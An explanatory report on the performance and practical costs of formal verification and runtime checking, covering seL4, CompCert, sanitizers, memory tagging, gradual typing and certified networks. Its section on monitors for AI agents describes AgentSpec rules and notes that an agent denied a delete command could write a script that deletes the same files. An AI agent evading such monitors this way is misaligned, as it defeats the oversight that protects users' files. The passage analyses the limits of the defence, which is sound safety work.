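The results improve over time, but only partly because of better tools. DFSCQ is faster than FSCQ but has a lower ratio, because it was tested on a faster drive and against a baseline that didn't have to flush every call. vKV did better against Redis than IronKV had, but in vKV's tests both stores also waited for the same kind of disk, which makes a difference in processor time look smaller. VeriBetrKV has the lowest ratio although it runs as C++, so a fast language isn't enough without a tuned cache.

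The newer tools have mainly removed a limit on how far developers can optimise verified code. With extraction, developers had little control over how the program used memory, and more proof work would not have made the Haskell code as fast as C. In Go or Rust, they can write the same optimisations as other programmers, provided they can prove them correct.

A stronger guarantee doesn't have to make a system slower either. *Using Dynamically Layered Definite Releases for Verifying the RefFS File System* (2024) presents RefFS, a file system with a proof that its operations always finish. The earlier verified file system AtomFS lacks this proof, yet RefFS is faster overall. The verification method also exposed a flaw in Linux's file-locking scheme that could freeze the whole operating system, and Linux's maintainers confirmed the flaw.

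### Where the bugs were

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified projects IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 by reading the code, writing tests, and disrupting the network and file system while the programs ran.

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
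| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification and its tests | 2 | IronFleet's specification lets a repeated request run twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Several of the bugs were serious. Chapar should never show a client a reply before the request that caused it, but its unverified code accepted duplicate network packets, which could overwrite newer data and break this rule. One Verdi bug let a client inject commands into the server.

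Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems. This is their most informative result, because agreement protocols are easy to get wrong, and many of the known bugs they examined in mature unverified systems were in the protocols. All 16 bugs they found in the verified systems were at the boundaries, in parts that typically have only a few hundred lines. Parts this small are practical to test thoroughly, and the team's own testing tool could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search may have missed bugs.

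DaisyNFS shows a similar pattern. Of the eleven bugs an outside tester found, six were in unverified code, three were in the specification, and two came from gaps in the NFS standard, which doesn't forbid, for example, moving a directory into itself. A separate tool that simulates crashes found no errors.

For comparison, *Fawkes* (Wu, Liang et al., 2025) tested eight popular unverified databases for data loss and corruption after a failure, and found 48 new bugs. The numbers can't be turned into a ratio, because the programs differ greatly in size and the testers used different methods. But the database bugs were of the kind that crash-safety proofs are meant to rule out.

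Most of these proofs don't guarantee that the system will respond. *Verified BetrFS*, the documentation for VeriBetrKV's code, says that its proof lacks this guarantee, and Grove can't prove that a system will respond either. When VeriBetrKV's developers ran it, they saw no wrong answers or lost data, but it did hang or slow down. IronFleet is an exception because its proof also shows that the system keeps making progress under stated assumptions about the network.

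### Lighter checking

Many firms check their storage systems without proving them correct. Amazon's S3 storage service uses ShardStore, a key-value store with more than 40,000 lines of Rust. Amazon's engineers wrote small, simple programs that define what each part of ShardStore should do. Automated tests run long random sequences of operations, including crashes, on both these programs and ShardStore, and report any difference. Another tool tries many orders in which threads might run. In 2021 the engineers reported that these checks had kept 16 problems out of the released product, including subtle errors in crash recovery and concurrency.

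The checks run before release, so they don't slow ShardStore down. Engineers without training in formal methods can extend them when they add a feature, and the team can use any optimisation, even one that nobody could prove correct. But the checks cover only the sequences that the tests run, so they could still miss a rare combination like the one in ext4.

*SquirrelFS* uses a method between testing and proof. It encodes the required order of disk updates in Rust's type system, so the ordinary Rust compiler rejects code that makes the updates in the wrong order. This check covers every execution and needs no separate proof, but it covers only crash consistency, not whether the file system returns the right data.

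## Programs checked while they run

A runtime checker is code that looks for violations while a program runs, so it can catch errors that pre-release tests like ShardStore's have missed. It needs no proof, which makes it practical for programs of millions of lines, but it has to repeat its checks on every run. Measured slowdowns range from a fraction of one per cent to more than a hundredfold.

Many of these checkers look for memory errors. A C or C++ program can read or write past the end of an array (an out-of-bounds access) or keep using a block of memory after freeing it (a use-after-free). The language doesn't require checks for either error, and attackers exploit both.

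### How AddressSanitizer works

Google's engineers released AddressSanitizer in 2011 and described it the following year. As Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012), in *AddressSanitizer*, explain, the tool keeps a record of which bytes the program may use, called shadow memory. Blocks of memory start at multiples of eight. In any aligned group of eight bytes, the usable ones therefore come first, and a single shadow byte can describe the whole group. A value of 0 means that all eight bytes are usable, a value k from 1 to 7 means that only the first k are, and a negative value means that none are. The checker finds the shadow byte with

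shadow address = (address ÷ 8, rounded down) + offset,

where the offset is a constant chosen for each platform.

Suppose the offset is 100,000 and the program allocates 13 bytes at address 4,000. The shadow byte for addresses 4,000 to 4,007 is at 4,000 / 8 + 100,000 = 100,500 and holds 0. The next shadow byte, at 100,501, holds 5 because only five of the next eight bytes belong to the block.

The compiler inserts a check before each read or write. The check loads the shadow byte, and if it is 0 the program carries on. If it is positive, the access is an error when

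(address mod 8) + size of access > k.

For a four-byte read at address 4,008, the check computes 0 + 4 = 4, which is within the limit of 5. For a four-byte read at 4,012, it computes 4 + 4 = 8, which is over the limit, so the program prints a report and stops.

AddressSanitizer also replaces the functions that allocate memory. Its versions leave guard zones between blocks and mark them as unusable, so a small overrun lands in a guard zone instead of a neighbouring block. When the program frees a block, AddressSanitizer marks it as unusable and holds it in a queue, 256 MB long by default, before the program can reuse it. While the block is in the queue, an access through an old pointer hits marked memory.

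The checks miss some errors. An access 400 bytes past the end of an array may land past the guard zone in another valid block. A program that frees a lot of memory may push a block out of the queue before the faulty access happens. A four-byte write that starts at the seventh byte of an eight-byte block passes the check because the shadow byte for the group is 0. Serebryany and colleagues did not fix this last problem because every fix they thought of slowed down ordinary accesses.

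### What the sanitizers cost

On the SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks, AddressSanitizer slowed programs by 73% on average, or by 26% when it checked only writes. Two text-processing programs that allocate a lot of memory took about 2.6 times as long. Total memory use was 3.37 times the original, mostly because of guard zones.

Serebryany and colleagues tested with lighter settings than the defaults. They used smaller guard zones, turned off the queue, and didn't record which function had requested each block. The compiler project LLVM, which maintains the tool, gives 2x as the typical slowdown in its current *AddressSanitizer* documentation. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) measured an overhead of 106% on one benchmark, which is consistent with a 2x slowdown.

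LLVM has three related tools. MemorySanitizer looks for uses of memory that the program never initialised. ThreadSanitizer looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer looks for operations such as integer overflow. The current figures for MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer come from LLVM's documents of the same names, and the early ThreadSanitizer figures come from slides at a Linux Foundation (2013) event.

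| Checker | Early measurement of running time | Current documentation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 1.73x | about 2x | 3.37x |
| MemorySanitizer | 2.5x | about 3x | 2x |
| ThreadSanitizer | 1.8x to 3.4x on three programs | 5x to 15x | 5x to 10x |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | | "small", with no figure | no shadow memory |

MemorySanitizer is slower than AddressSanitizer because it tracks uninitialised data through copies and calculations, which adds work to most instructions, not only memory accesses. ThreadSanitizer records which threads recently used each memory location. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer mostly checks values the program already has.

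A company that ran its services under ThreadSanitizer would need at least five times as many processors. Developers therefore use tools like this mainly in testing, where a slowdown of 2x is very good. A program takes about 20 times as long to run under Valgrind, an older checker that rewrites the compiled program as it runs. AddressSanitizer was fast enough for Google to run it regularly on the Chromium browser, where it found over 300 bugs in ten months.

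AddressSanitizer is unsuitable for released programs, even with computing power to spare. The LLVM project warns that developers didn't write the tool's runtime library to withstand attacks, so it could make the finished program less secure.

### Bounds checks in production

Google keeps a narrower check turned on in its C++ programs, which store much of their data in standard containers, such as vectors, that record their own length. A hardened version of the standard library compares each index with that length before using it. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average performance loss of 0.30% across its services, including Search, Gmail and YouTube.

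Engineers there had thought that bounds checks would slow programs too much for production use, according to slides hosted by LLVM (2025). They credit the smaller slowdown partly to earlier improvements in LLVM, made for other languages with built-in bounds checks. Profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler uses measurements from real runs, also made a big difference. Removing one unnecessary check brought the figure down from 0.35%.

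The checks have uncovered more than 1,000 bugs. After engineers fixed them, the rate of crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by 30%. Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year.

The hardened library, which adds 0.30% overhead on average, checks much less than AddressSanitizer does. It doesn't check ordinary pointers or detect most uses of freed memory, and a few performance-critical pieces of code still skip its checks. The average also includes all the time that services spend on other work. Even so, 0.30% is about three extra servers for every thousand, and Google calls the computing resources needed at its scale substantial.

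LLVM's *Hardening Modes* describes modes that let developers choose how much to check. The "fast" mode has only the checks most important for security, and "extensive" adds others. The "debug" mode, which is for testing only, includes some checks that may be very slow.

Rust, a language designed for memory safety, checks array indices by default. Its compiler can often drop the check, and a loop that goes through a list element by element doesn't need an index. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* compares Rust and Go with C programs that had protections added. Rust had the lowest mean running time on eight of nine benchmarks, but the lowest minimum time on only four. The programs differ in more than their checks, so these results don't isolate the slowdown from bounds checking, but they make a large slowdown unlikely.

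A checker can also save time by checking only a few blocks of memory. Google's GWP-ASan picks a small random sample of allocations and places each next to a page of memory that the processor blocks the program from accessing. All other accesses run at full speed, and its developers describe the overhead as near zero. If it samples one allocation in 5,000, it will almost certainly miss a bug that occurs once on one user's computer, but it should catch about 200 cases if the bug occurs once on each of a million computers. The developer can then fix the bug, but the other 999,800 users get little benefit until that happens.

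### Memory tagging

Processors can do some of the checking themselves. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives each 16-byte piece of memory a four-bit tag and stores a tag in the unused upper bits of each pointer. The allocator gives a new block a random tag and puts the same one in the pointer. The processor compares the two tags on every access. A pointer to the wrong block has a 15 in 16 chance of causing a mismatch.

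Allocators can choose memory tags so that some common errors are always caught. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes an allocator for the database Redis that gives neighbouring blocks different tags and reserves one tag for freed memory. An overrun into the next block then always fails, and so does any use of freed memory before it is reused. But an attacker who can discover the tags may be able to forge a pointer that passes the check.

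In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed MTE on real chips. In immediate mode, the processor stops a bad access before it takes effect. In deferred mode, it sets a flag that the operating system usually reads at the program's next system call.

| Processor core | Mode | Benchmarks | Average overhead | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8, fastest core | Immediate | SPEC 2006 | 56% | 564% |
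| Pixel 8, fastest core | Deferred | SPEC 2006 | 8% | 21% |
| Pixel 8, middle core | Immediate | SPEC 2006 | 23% | 83% |
| Pixel 8, middle core | Deferred | SPEC 2006 | 18% | 82% |
| AmpereOne server chip | Immediate | SPEC 2006 | 10% | 43% |
| AmpereOne server chip | Immediate | SPEC 2017 | 3% | 14% |
| Apple M5 | Immediate | SPEC 2017 | 2% | 12% |

The 564% slowdown comes from one program with a tight loop full of writes. The Pixel's fastest core doesn't start a write until it has checked the previous write's tag. The same program slows by only 1% on the phone's middle core, so the loss comes from how Arm designed the fastest core, not from tagging in general. Ampere confirmed that a different flaw caused its 43% slowdown and says its next chip fixes it.

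The cache server Memcached ran up to 40% slower on AmpereOne, even when it used no tags itself, because Linux was making the processor check tags on the kernel's own memory. After Noh and colleagues patched Linux, the overhead fell below 5%. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) reports a mid-single-digit percentage overhead overall for data-centre programs.

Meignan--Masson and colleagues also used an AmpereOne machine, and found average overheads of 1% for Redis and 7% for the key-value store LevelDB. MySQL slowed by at most 6%. Some individual operations slowed much more. One query in the database DuckDB took 55% longer, against a median of 2% for the others, and a simple linked list slowed by 33% to 62%. Whole databases also spend time parsing queries and writing logs, so the checks take a smaller share of the running time, as with the microbenchmarks discussed earlier.

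CHERI is a design in which every pointer carries its own bounds and permissions. It always catches out-of-bounds accesses, instead of 15 times in 16, but its pointers are twice as large, so fewer fit in the processor's caches. In tests on a prototype board, it slowed Redis by 5% and LevelDB by 53%.

### Fil-C and the spread of costs

Fil-C, a compiler written mainly by Filip Pizlo, gives C programs similar protection on ordinary processors. According to *Fil-C* (Alden, 2025), the program sees normal 64-bit pointers, while the compiler keeps each pointer's bounds in a separate place that the program can't reach. Loading a pointer from memory therefore requires loading its bounds too, and structures that contain pointers take up twice the memory. A garbage collector reuses a freed block only after every pointer to it is gone, so Fil-C can't miss a use-after-free the way AddressSanitizer can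 when its queue overflows.

According to Fil-C's documentation, most programs run about four times slower when compiled with Fil-C. Chugh (2026) gives slowdowns of about 1.5x in good cases and 4x in bad ones. Alden used the Bash shell compiled with Fil-C and noticed no difference, since a shell spends most of its time waiting for other programs. Python, OpenSSH and Emacs also work, according to the Fil-C project.

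Overheads range from 0.3% to 300% because tools differ in how often they check and how long each check takes. A check that takes two clock cycles adds 0.33% if the program needs one every 600 cycles, and 50% if it needs one every four. Google's library checks only container accesses, and the compiler removes many of those checks, whereas AddressSanitizer checks nearly every memory access. A vector's length is usually already in a register, but AddressSanitizer has to fetch a shadow byte and Fil-C may have to fetch a pointer's bounds. A fetch that misses the cache can take a hundred cycles or more. MTE compares tags in hardware alongside the access, which is why its overhead can be close to zero on one core and very high on another.

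### Contracts

The checks described so far apply the same rule to every program, while a contract states what one particular function requires and guarantees. Bertrand Meyer built contracts into the language Eiffel in the 1980s. A precondition must hold when the function is called, a postcondition must hold when the function finishes, and a class invariant must hold whenever other code can use the object. Developers can choose which of these to check at run time.

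A contract can take far longer to check than the function takes to run. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list of a million by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 comparisons. Its precondition is that the list is sorted, and checking that takes 999,999 comparisons, about 50,000 times as many. Checking that a sorting function's output is in order takes a single pass, which is short compared with the sorting itself.

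The C++26 standard adds contracts to C++. For each build, developers can have the program ignore them, report a violation and continue, report it and stop, or stop at once. Dargo (2026), in *C++26*, notes that contracts are first used in the hardened standard library, since the major implementations already had such checks but each had its own version. The C++ expert Herb Sutter points out that reading an uninitialised local variable, one of the errors MemorySanitizer looks for, is also no longer undefined behaviour in C++26, and that programs get this change just by being recompiled.

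### Gradual typing

In a gradually typed language, programmers can add types to some modules of a program and leave the others untyped. The compiler checks the typed modules in advance. When an untyped module passes a value to a typed one, the program has to check that value at run time.

Checking a single number takes almost no time. Checking a function is harder, because no quick test can show that it will always return a number. The language therefore wraps the function in code that checks the arguments and result of every call. A function that crosses the boundary repeatedly may end up with several wrappers.

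In *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?*, Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues (2016) measured how much run-time type checks slow programs in Typed Racket by timing every combination of typed and untyped modules. One program had six modules, giving 64 combinations. Compared with the untyped version, the fully typed version ran about 30% faster, but the worst mixture was more than 100 times slower. A team adding types one module at a time could easily hit such a mixture along the way. TypeScript avoids this slowdown by discarding types before the program runs, but a value of the wrong type can then pass from untyped to typed code unnoticed.

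### Monitors and rules for AI agents

Some rules concern the order of events. For example, a Java program that is going through a list with an iterator must not change the list directly and then request the next element from the iterator, although each action is allowed on its own. To check this rule, a runtime verification monitor keeps a small state machine for each pair of list and iterator. Creating the iterator puts the machine in the "valid" state, and changing the list directly moves it to "outdated". Requesting the next element in the "outdated" state is a violation.

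Each step of a state machine takes little time, but a program may create millions of iterators, and the monitor has to find the right state machine for each event and discard the machines it no longer needs. *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties* (Jin, Meredith and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to discard them earlier. On DaCapo, a standard set of Java programs, the system had an average overhead of 15%, about half that of the earlier system JavaMOP.

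Monitoring many rules at once takes longer. In *How Good Are the Specs?*, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) ran the tests of 200 open-source projects while monitoring 199 rules from earlier research, and the tests took up to 4.3 times as long on average. The monitors led to 95 bug reports, but 83% of the 652 violations of hand-written rules that the team inspected were false alarms. In production, a monitor that stopped the program at every violation would have caused many more failures than it prevented.

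Similar monitors can check the actions of AI agents, which call tools such as a command line or a browser. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun present a language for writing the rules that such a monitor enforces. Each rule has an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to run a command, a rule can check whether the command would delete files outside the project folder and, if so, ask the user first. The response could also be to block the action or have the model reconsider it.

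The rules prevented over 90% of the unsafe actions by code-writing agents in the tests, and evaluating the rules took milliseconds. A language model often needs seconds to choose an action, so the added delay would usually be well below 1% of that time. As with bounds checks, the relative slowdown depends on how much work happens between checks, and here there is a lot. This estimate excludes the time a user takes to answer and any second call to the model that a rule requires, which could double the time that step takes.

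A rule also covers only what its author thought of. An agent that can't run a delete command might write a script that deletes the same files, and a rule that checks only the text of commands would let the script run. Nobody has defined "harmful action" as exactly as "inside the block" is defined for a memory access, so low delay is not evidence of good protection.

### Stopping the program, or proving the check unnecessary

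A runtime check is weaker than a proof because it shows only that the current run has not broken the rule so far. The difference matters most when a check fails, because often the only safe choice is to stop the program. Stopping is acceptable for a web server that restarts in a second, and much better than letting an attacker in, but it may not be acceptable for software flying an aircraft.

When a proof shows that a check can never fail, the compiler can delete it. Consider a loop that fills an array of 100 numbers:

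```
for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++)
    x[i] = 0;
```

If a loop's index into an array of at least 100 elements starts at 0 and only increases, and the loop body runs only while the index is below 100, every access is in bounds and a bounds check would waste time. Compilers find many such proofs on their own. If the array's length could change inside the loop, the proof would fail and the check would have to stay.

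Serebryany and colleagues suggested removing checks of this kind from AddressSanitizer. Class slides from the University of Michigan report that a 2022 version with fewer checks ran nearly 30% faster. *SafeFFI* (2025) uses Rust's type system in a similar way. It checks pointers where they pass from unsafe code into safe code, since the compiler has already checked the safe code's accesses. Ten Rust programs took 2.3 to 4.2 times as long to compile with all of *SafeFFI*'s checks, compared with 5.7 to 43 times for an earlier tool, RustSan.

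The largest savings are in gradual typing. *Corpse Reviver* (Moy, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2021) analysed the untyped modules of a dozen programs and proved that almost none of the boundary checks could fail. Removing those checks cut the worst slowdown from 80.6x to 1.5x. The median slowdown had been 2.5x, and afterwards most of the programs had none.

Such a proof holds only if its assumptions do. Engineers left some number conversions in the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software without error handling to save processor time, after reasoning that the values could not get too large. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5, which reused the software in 1996, gained horizontal speed faster, and one value became too large for 16 bits. The conversion failed, and the guidance computer shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup computer, which ran the same program, had already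 shut down for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight.

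## Features and hardware that verified systems lack

A speed test of a verified and an unverified program doesn't measure the tasks that only the unverified one can perform, or the years users waited for the verified one. seL4 passes messages about as fast as the best unverified kernels of its family, so missing features and late proofs are probably a larger drawback than lost speed.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

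seL4 can be built for different processor types and with different options, and the proofs hold only for some combinations. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the verified combinations, but it predates two proofs from the summer of 2026. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification project, announced that it had proved the mixed-criticality systems (MCS) version correct on RISC-V. This is the real-time version that LionsOS uses. In August, the company finished the proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality on 64-bit Arm. In March, Heiser had expected the MCS proof in 2027 and the confidentiality proof by mid-2026.

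| Proved property or version | 32-bit Arm | 64-bit Arm | 64-bit RISC-V | 64-bit x86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C code matches the specification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fast path for messages | Yes | Yes | Under way | No |
| Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machine code matches the C code | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MCS version | Design only | Under way | C code | No |
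| Several cores | No | No | No | No |

32-bit Arm has the most proofs, but the configuration with all of them doesn't support floating-point arithmetic or virtual machines. On every processor, the proofs also leave out the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which memory a device can access.

The proved x86 configuration omits the fast path, the optimised code that handles the most common messages, so the Intel message times given earlier almost certainly depend on unproved code. The 32-bit Arm times are better evidence that proved code can be fast. The LionsOS network tests ran on Arm and Intel processors, so the new RISC-V proof doesn't cover those results either.

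### How long the proofs took to arrive

Klein and colleagues finished the first correctness proof of the seL4 kernel, for 32-bit Arm, on 29 July 2009. Later versions of the kernel came out before their proofs. Version 4.0.0 introduced 64-bit x86 support in 2016, and its announcement scheduled the proof for the first half of 2017. The timeline in Sillitoe's *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026) dates that proof to 2018.

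| Version | First release | Correctness proof | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit x86 | December 2016 | 2018 | 1 to 2 years |
| 64-bit RISC-V | 2018 | 2020 | about 2 years |
| 64-bit Arm | 2017 | April 2024 | about 7 years |
| MCS | April 2018 | June 2026, RISC-V only | 8 years |
| Several cores | 2016 or earlier | planned for mid to late 2028 | about 12 years |

The seL4 developers published a pre-release of the MCS feature in April 2018 and added it to the main kernel in November 2019, still unproved. Keynote slides from August 2020, *The Formally Verified seL4 Microkernel High-Assurance Foundation* (2020), give 2020 as the expected completion date for the proof.

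Much of the delay came from a shortage of money. In the comments under microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), a post on his own blog, Heiser writes that the MCS proof was under way but not fully funded. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the seL4 Foundation describes how one gift paid for the framework of theorems about the kernel's 500 or so C functions, and asks for more money to finish the proof. The eight years therefore reflect what customers and governments would pay for as well as how hard the proof was.

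seL4's proofs don't cover its existing multicore version, in which all the cores share one kernel. The proofs assume that nothing interferes with the kernel while it runs, which isn't true when another core can change the same data. Proofcraft is working on a different design, a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the planned multikernel proof for the third quarter of 2028 and gives no date for proving the shared version. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) calls seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel, but adds in a footnote that this applies "only when running on a single core".

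Waiting also affects early users of a feature. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap*, a feature can enter the main version only if it has a proof or does not affect the proved configurations. Until then, the proof work may reveal design flaws that require changes to the feature's interface, and early users then have to adapt their programs.

Sometimes the proof itself restricted what the kernel could do. The confidentiality proof used to require a timetable, compiled into the kernel, that gave each group of programs the same time slices for as long as the system ran. A virtual machine needs long slices while it starts up and short ones afterwards, so that every group can respond quickly, but the kernel had to use one timetable for both. Version 15.0.0 of the kernel, released in 2026, can switch between several timetables. Proofcraft wrote the code and the proof together,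 so in this case users didn't have to wait for the proof.

### Bugs in the unproved parts

Serious bugs have survived for years in seL4 configurations without proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a bookkeeping error in x86 virtual machine support that let a program crash the whole system. The error had been there since version 4.0.0, almost nine years earlier. The foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) reports a fix for a crash that affected virtual machines on multicore Arm systems. According to the release, nobody had tested this configuration thoroughly, though it was "generally assumed to be working".

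The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a worse bug, which let a virtual machine and the program managing it together run their own code with the kernel's privileges on some x86 configurations. Another bug in the list let a program crash seL4 on verified 32-bit Arm configurations. The proofs did not rule it out because they assume the cache operations involved are correct. The MCS proofs exposed several of the other bugs.

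For seL4 17.0.0, the developers reviewed the code that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems fixed in that release. None of this contradicts the theorems, but it means that an operator who picks an unproved configuration for its features gets something closer to an ordinary, carefully written kernel.

### Ten thousand lines and forty million

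Linux has about 40 million lines of code, more than 3,000 times as many as seL4's 10,000 to 12,000. The ratio exaggerates the difference for any one user, since much of Linux is drivers for hardware that a given machine doesn't have. But seL4 has no drivers, file system or network code. The Linux scheduler alone has grown from about 11,000 lines in 2011 to over 30,000, according to Heiser and colleagues, which makes it roughly three times the size of seL4.

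Someone has to write the parts that a verified system lacks. Heiser and colleagues report that more than a decade after the seL4 kernel was verified, few products used it, and several companies had apparently abandoned projects after a few years because it was too hard to build on. Most of the successful projects had help from seL4's creators or hired several of their graduates.

LionsOS fills part of the gap by doing less than Linux. Its designers fix the set of components when they build the system, and they don't yet target phones or cloud servers. They write each policy for one use, which keeps the code short. An Ethernet driver for LionsOS has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. For devices without a native driver, LionsOS can run the Linux one inside a virtual machine, but this is slower and puts a great deal of unverified code back between the user and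 the device.

### What CompCert accepts

CompCert now compiles almost all of the C language as standardised in 2011, but it gained several features years after its first public release in 2008. Users waited until 2013 for 64-bit integers and until 2014 to define functions with a variable number of arguments. Support for 64-bit x86 processors, on sale since 2003, came in 2017, and support for 64-bit Arm followed in 2019. Position-independent code, which shared libraries need, arrived in September 2025.

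CompCert's theorem covers only single-threaded programs, and CompCert doesn't compile C++. Heiser and colleagues expect C++ to rule out a complete proof of Genode, the modular operating system they tested against LionsOS, for the foreseeable future.

CompCert has also lagged behind GCC in optimisations. GCC could replace function calls with the function's body in the late 1980s. CompCert gained this in July 2012, more than twenty years later, but it had been public for only four of those years. The lag is clearer for vectorisation, because GCC has been able to turn loops into vector code since 2005 and the official CompCert still can't.

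### Why larger systems are disproportionately hard

Proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. Heiser takes this rule from a 2015 paper by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, who compared the size of formal statements with the length of their proofs. Proof length is only a proxy for effort, but the pattern makes sense for a kernel like seL4, where every operation has to preserve every invariant. Doubling the number of operations and invariants from 10 each to 20 each raises the number of combinations to prove from 100 to 400.

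Under this rule, each new feature also takes more effort to add than the last. If effort is n² for a specification of size n, adding 10 units to a specification of 50 takes 60² − 50² = 1,100 units of effort, while adding 10 to a specification of 100 takes 110² − 100² = 2,100.

Splitting the system into modules ought to help. If k modules each have a specification of size n/k, the total effort is

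k × (n/k)² = n²/k.

A specification of size 100 takes 10,000 units of effort as one piece, but five modules of size 20 take 5 × 400 = 2,000.

Heiser calls this highly optimistic, mainly because the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the original. Each specification has to include the module's assumptions about its neighbours and the guarantees it gives them. If the combined specification is g times as long as the original, the effort becomes g²n²/k. With five modules and a combined specification 50% longer, the effort is 2.25/5, or 45% of the original instead of 20%. With four modules and a combined specification twice as long, there is no saving.

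The formula also leaves out the proof that the modules together do what the whole system should. In her keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that every component can behave as proved while the system stays unpredictable. Some programs are also hard to split into modules. Heiser sees little internal modularity to exploit in seL4 because its functions depend so closely on one another.

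Nobody could verify a system the size of Linux without splitting it into pieces. Linux has about 4,700 times as many lines of code as the 8,500 that the first seL4 proof covered. On the crude assumption that specifications grow in proportion to code, proving Linux in one piece would take 22 million times the effort of that proof (4,700 squared). Proving it in pieces the size of seL4 would take 4,700 times the effort, not counting the interfaces between them.

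LionsOS follows this reasoning. Most of its components have fewer than 500 lines, and because seL4 keeps them apart, engineers can verify each one separately. Automatic provers start to work on code of that size. In *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues (2024) verified a small library that LionsOS builds on, using tools that need no human guidance once someone has written the specification. Such tools search through the program's possible states, and Heiser and colleagues say that the complexity of code they can handle is still severely limited.

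### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program, so each change to the code may break it. The seL4 proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million, and people would never recheck that much by hand. Instead, the proof assistant replays the old proof on the new code, accepts every step that still works and stops at the ones that don't, so engineers can see where the change matters.

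Repairing the broken proof steps still takes work, and developers sometimes avoid it. One seL4 constant, which marks the top of the memory available to programs, has slightly different meanings on different processors. Correcting it would have broken existing programs and required changes to the proofs, so the developers kept it, marked it as outdated and added a second constant.

A machine-checked proof can also bring features to users sooner by replacing part of the manual review, as it did for BoringSSL's faster X25519 code. seL4's developers have automated part of the work of moving to new hardware. According to the seL4 Foundation, the proofs now support all of seL4's Arm platforms, and the project aims partly to let developers add a platform without a verification expert.

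AI has shortened the wait for missing features most visibly in compilers, where GPT-6-astra added several proved optimisations to the Lean port of CompCert within a day. Comparing its speed with that of human developers slightly overstates its ability, because it worked from a complete set of existing proofs. The compiler that aircraft makers have qualified still lacks these optimisations, and regulatory approval may take much longer than a day.

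Under the quadratic rule, if AI cut proof effort by a factor of 100, the same budget would cover a specification only ten times as large, unless engineers could also divide it into modules. However, Matichuk and colleagues measured proofs written by people, and AI-written proofs may not follow the same rule.

### Certified networks and frontier models

Certified neural networks are small because larger networks are harder to verify, not because they need longer specifications. "No perturbation within this radius changes the label" is the same short statement for a network of any size.

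Methods based on interval bounds get their strongest results on seven-layer networks, partly because the bounds loosen with each layer. LipNeXt, the largest of the Lipschitz networks described earlier, has one to two billion parameters. The leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the larger LipNeXt model.

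Certified networks have grown quickly. Hu and colleagues note that most earlier Lipschitz systems had 32 million parameters or fewer. In their ImageNet comparison, LipNeXt is about 40 times as large as LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 41.2% against LiResNet's 35.0% at a radius of 36/255, and 22.4% against 14.2% at radius 1. But size explains only part of such differences. On the smaller TinyImageNet photographs, a LipNeXt with only 64 million parameters certified 32.0% of images at 36/255, while an older network with 1.1 billion certified 23.2%.

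LipNeXt also lacks attention, the component that today's language models depend on most. Attention lets a model relate any word in a text to any other. It multiplies parts of its input together, and products are hard to bound. For example, the slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every x. LipNeXt instead uses one-pixel shifts, which move information only one step per layer.

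Randomized smoothing has no such restriction and could certify a classifier with a trillion parameters, but the operator would have to run that classifier thousands of times for each input.

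## What a proof costs, once or for every output

seL4's developers needed 11 or 12 person-years to prove the kernel's C code correct. Heiser gives 11, leaving out the reusable frameworks the team built along the way. Heiser and colleagues give about 12 and put the cost at $350 per line of code. The kernel had 8,500 lines of C at the time and the proof had 200,000 lines, about 24 for every line of C.

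Wang and colleagues say the first version of CompCert took about three person-years over five years, and they estimate that several dozen person-years have gone into it by now. IronFleet's two distributed systems took about 3.7 person-years. These totals include writing the programs, while Heiser's figure for seL4 covers only the proof.

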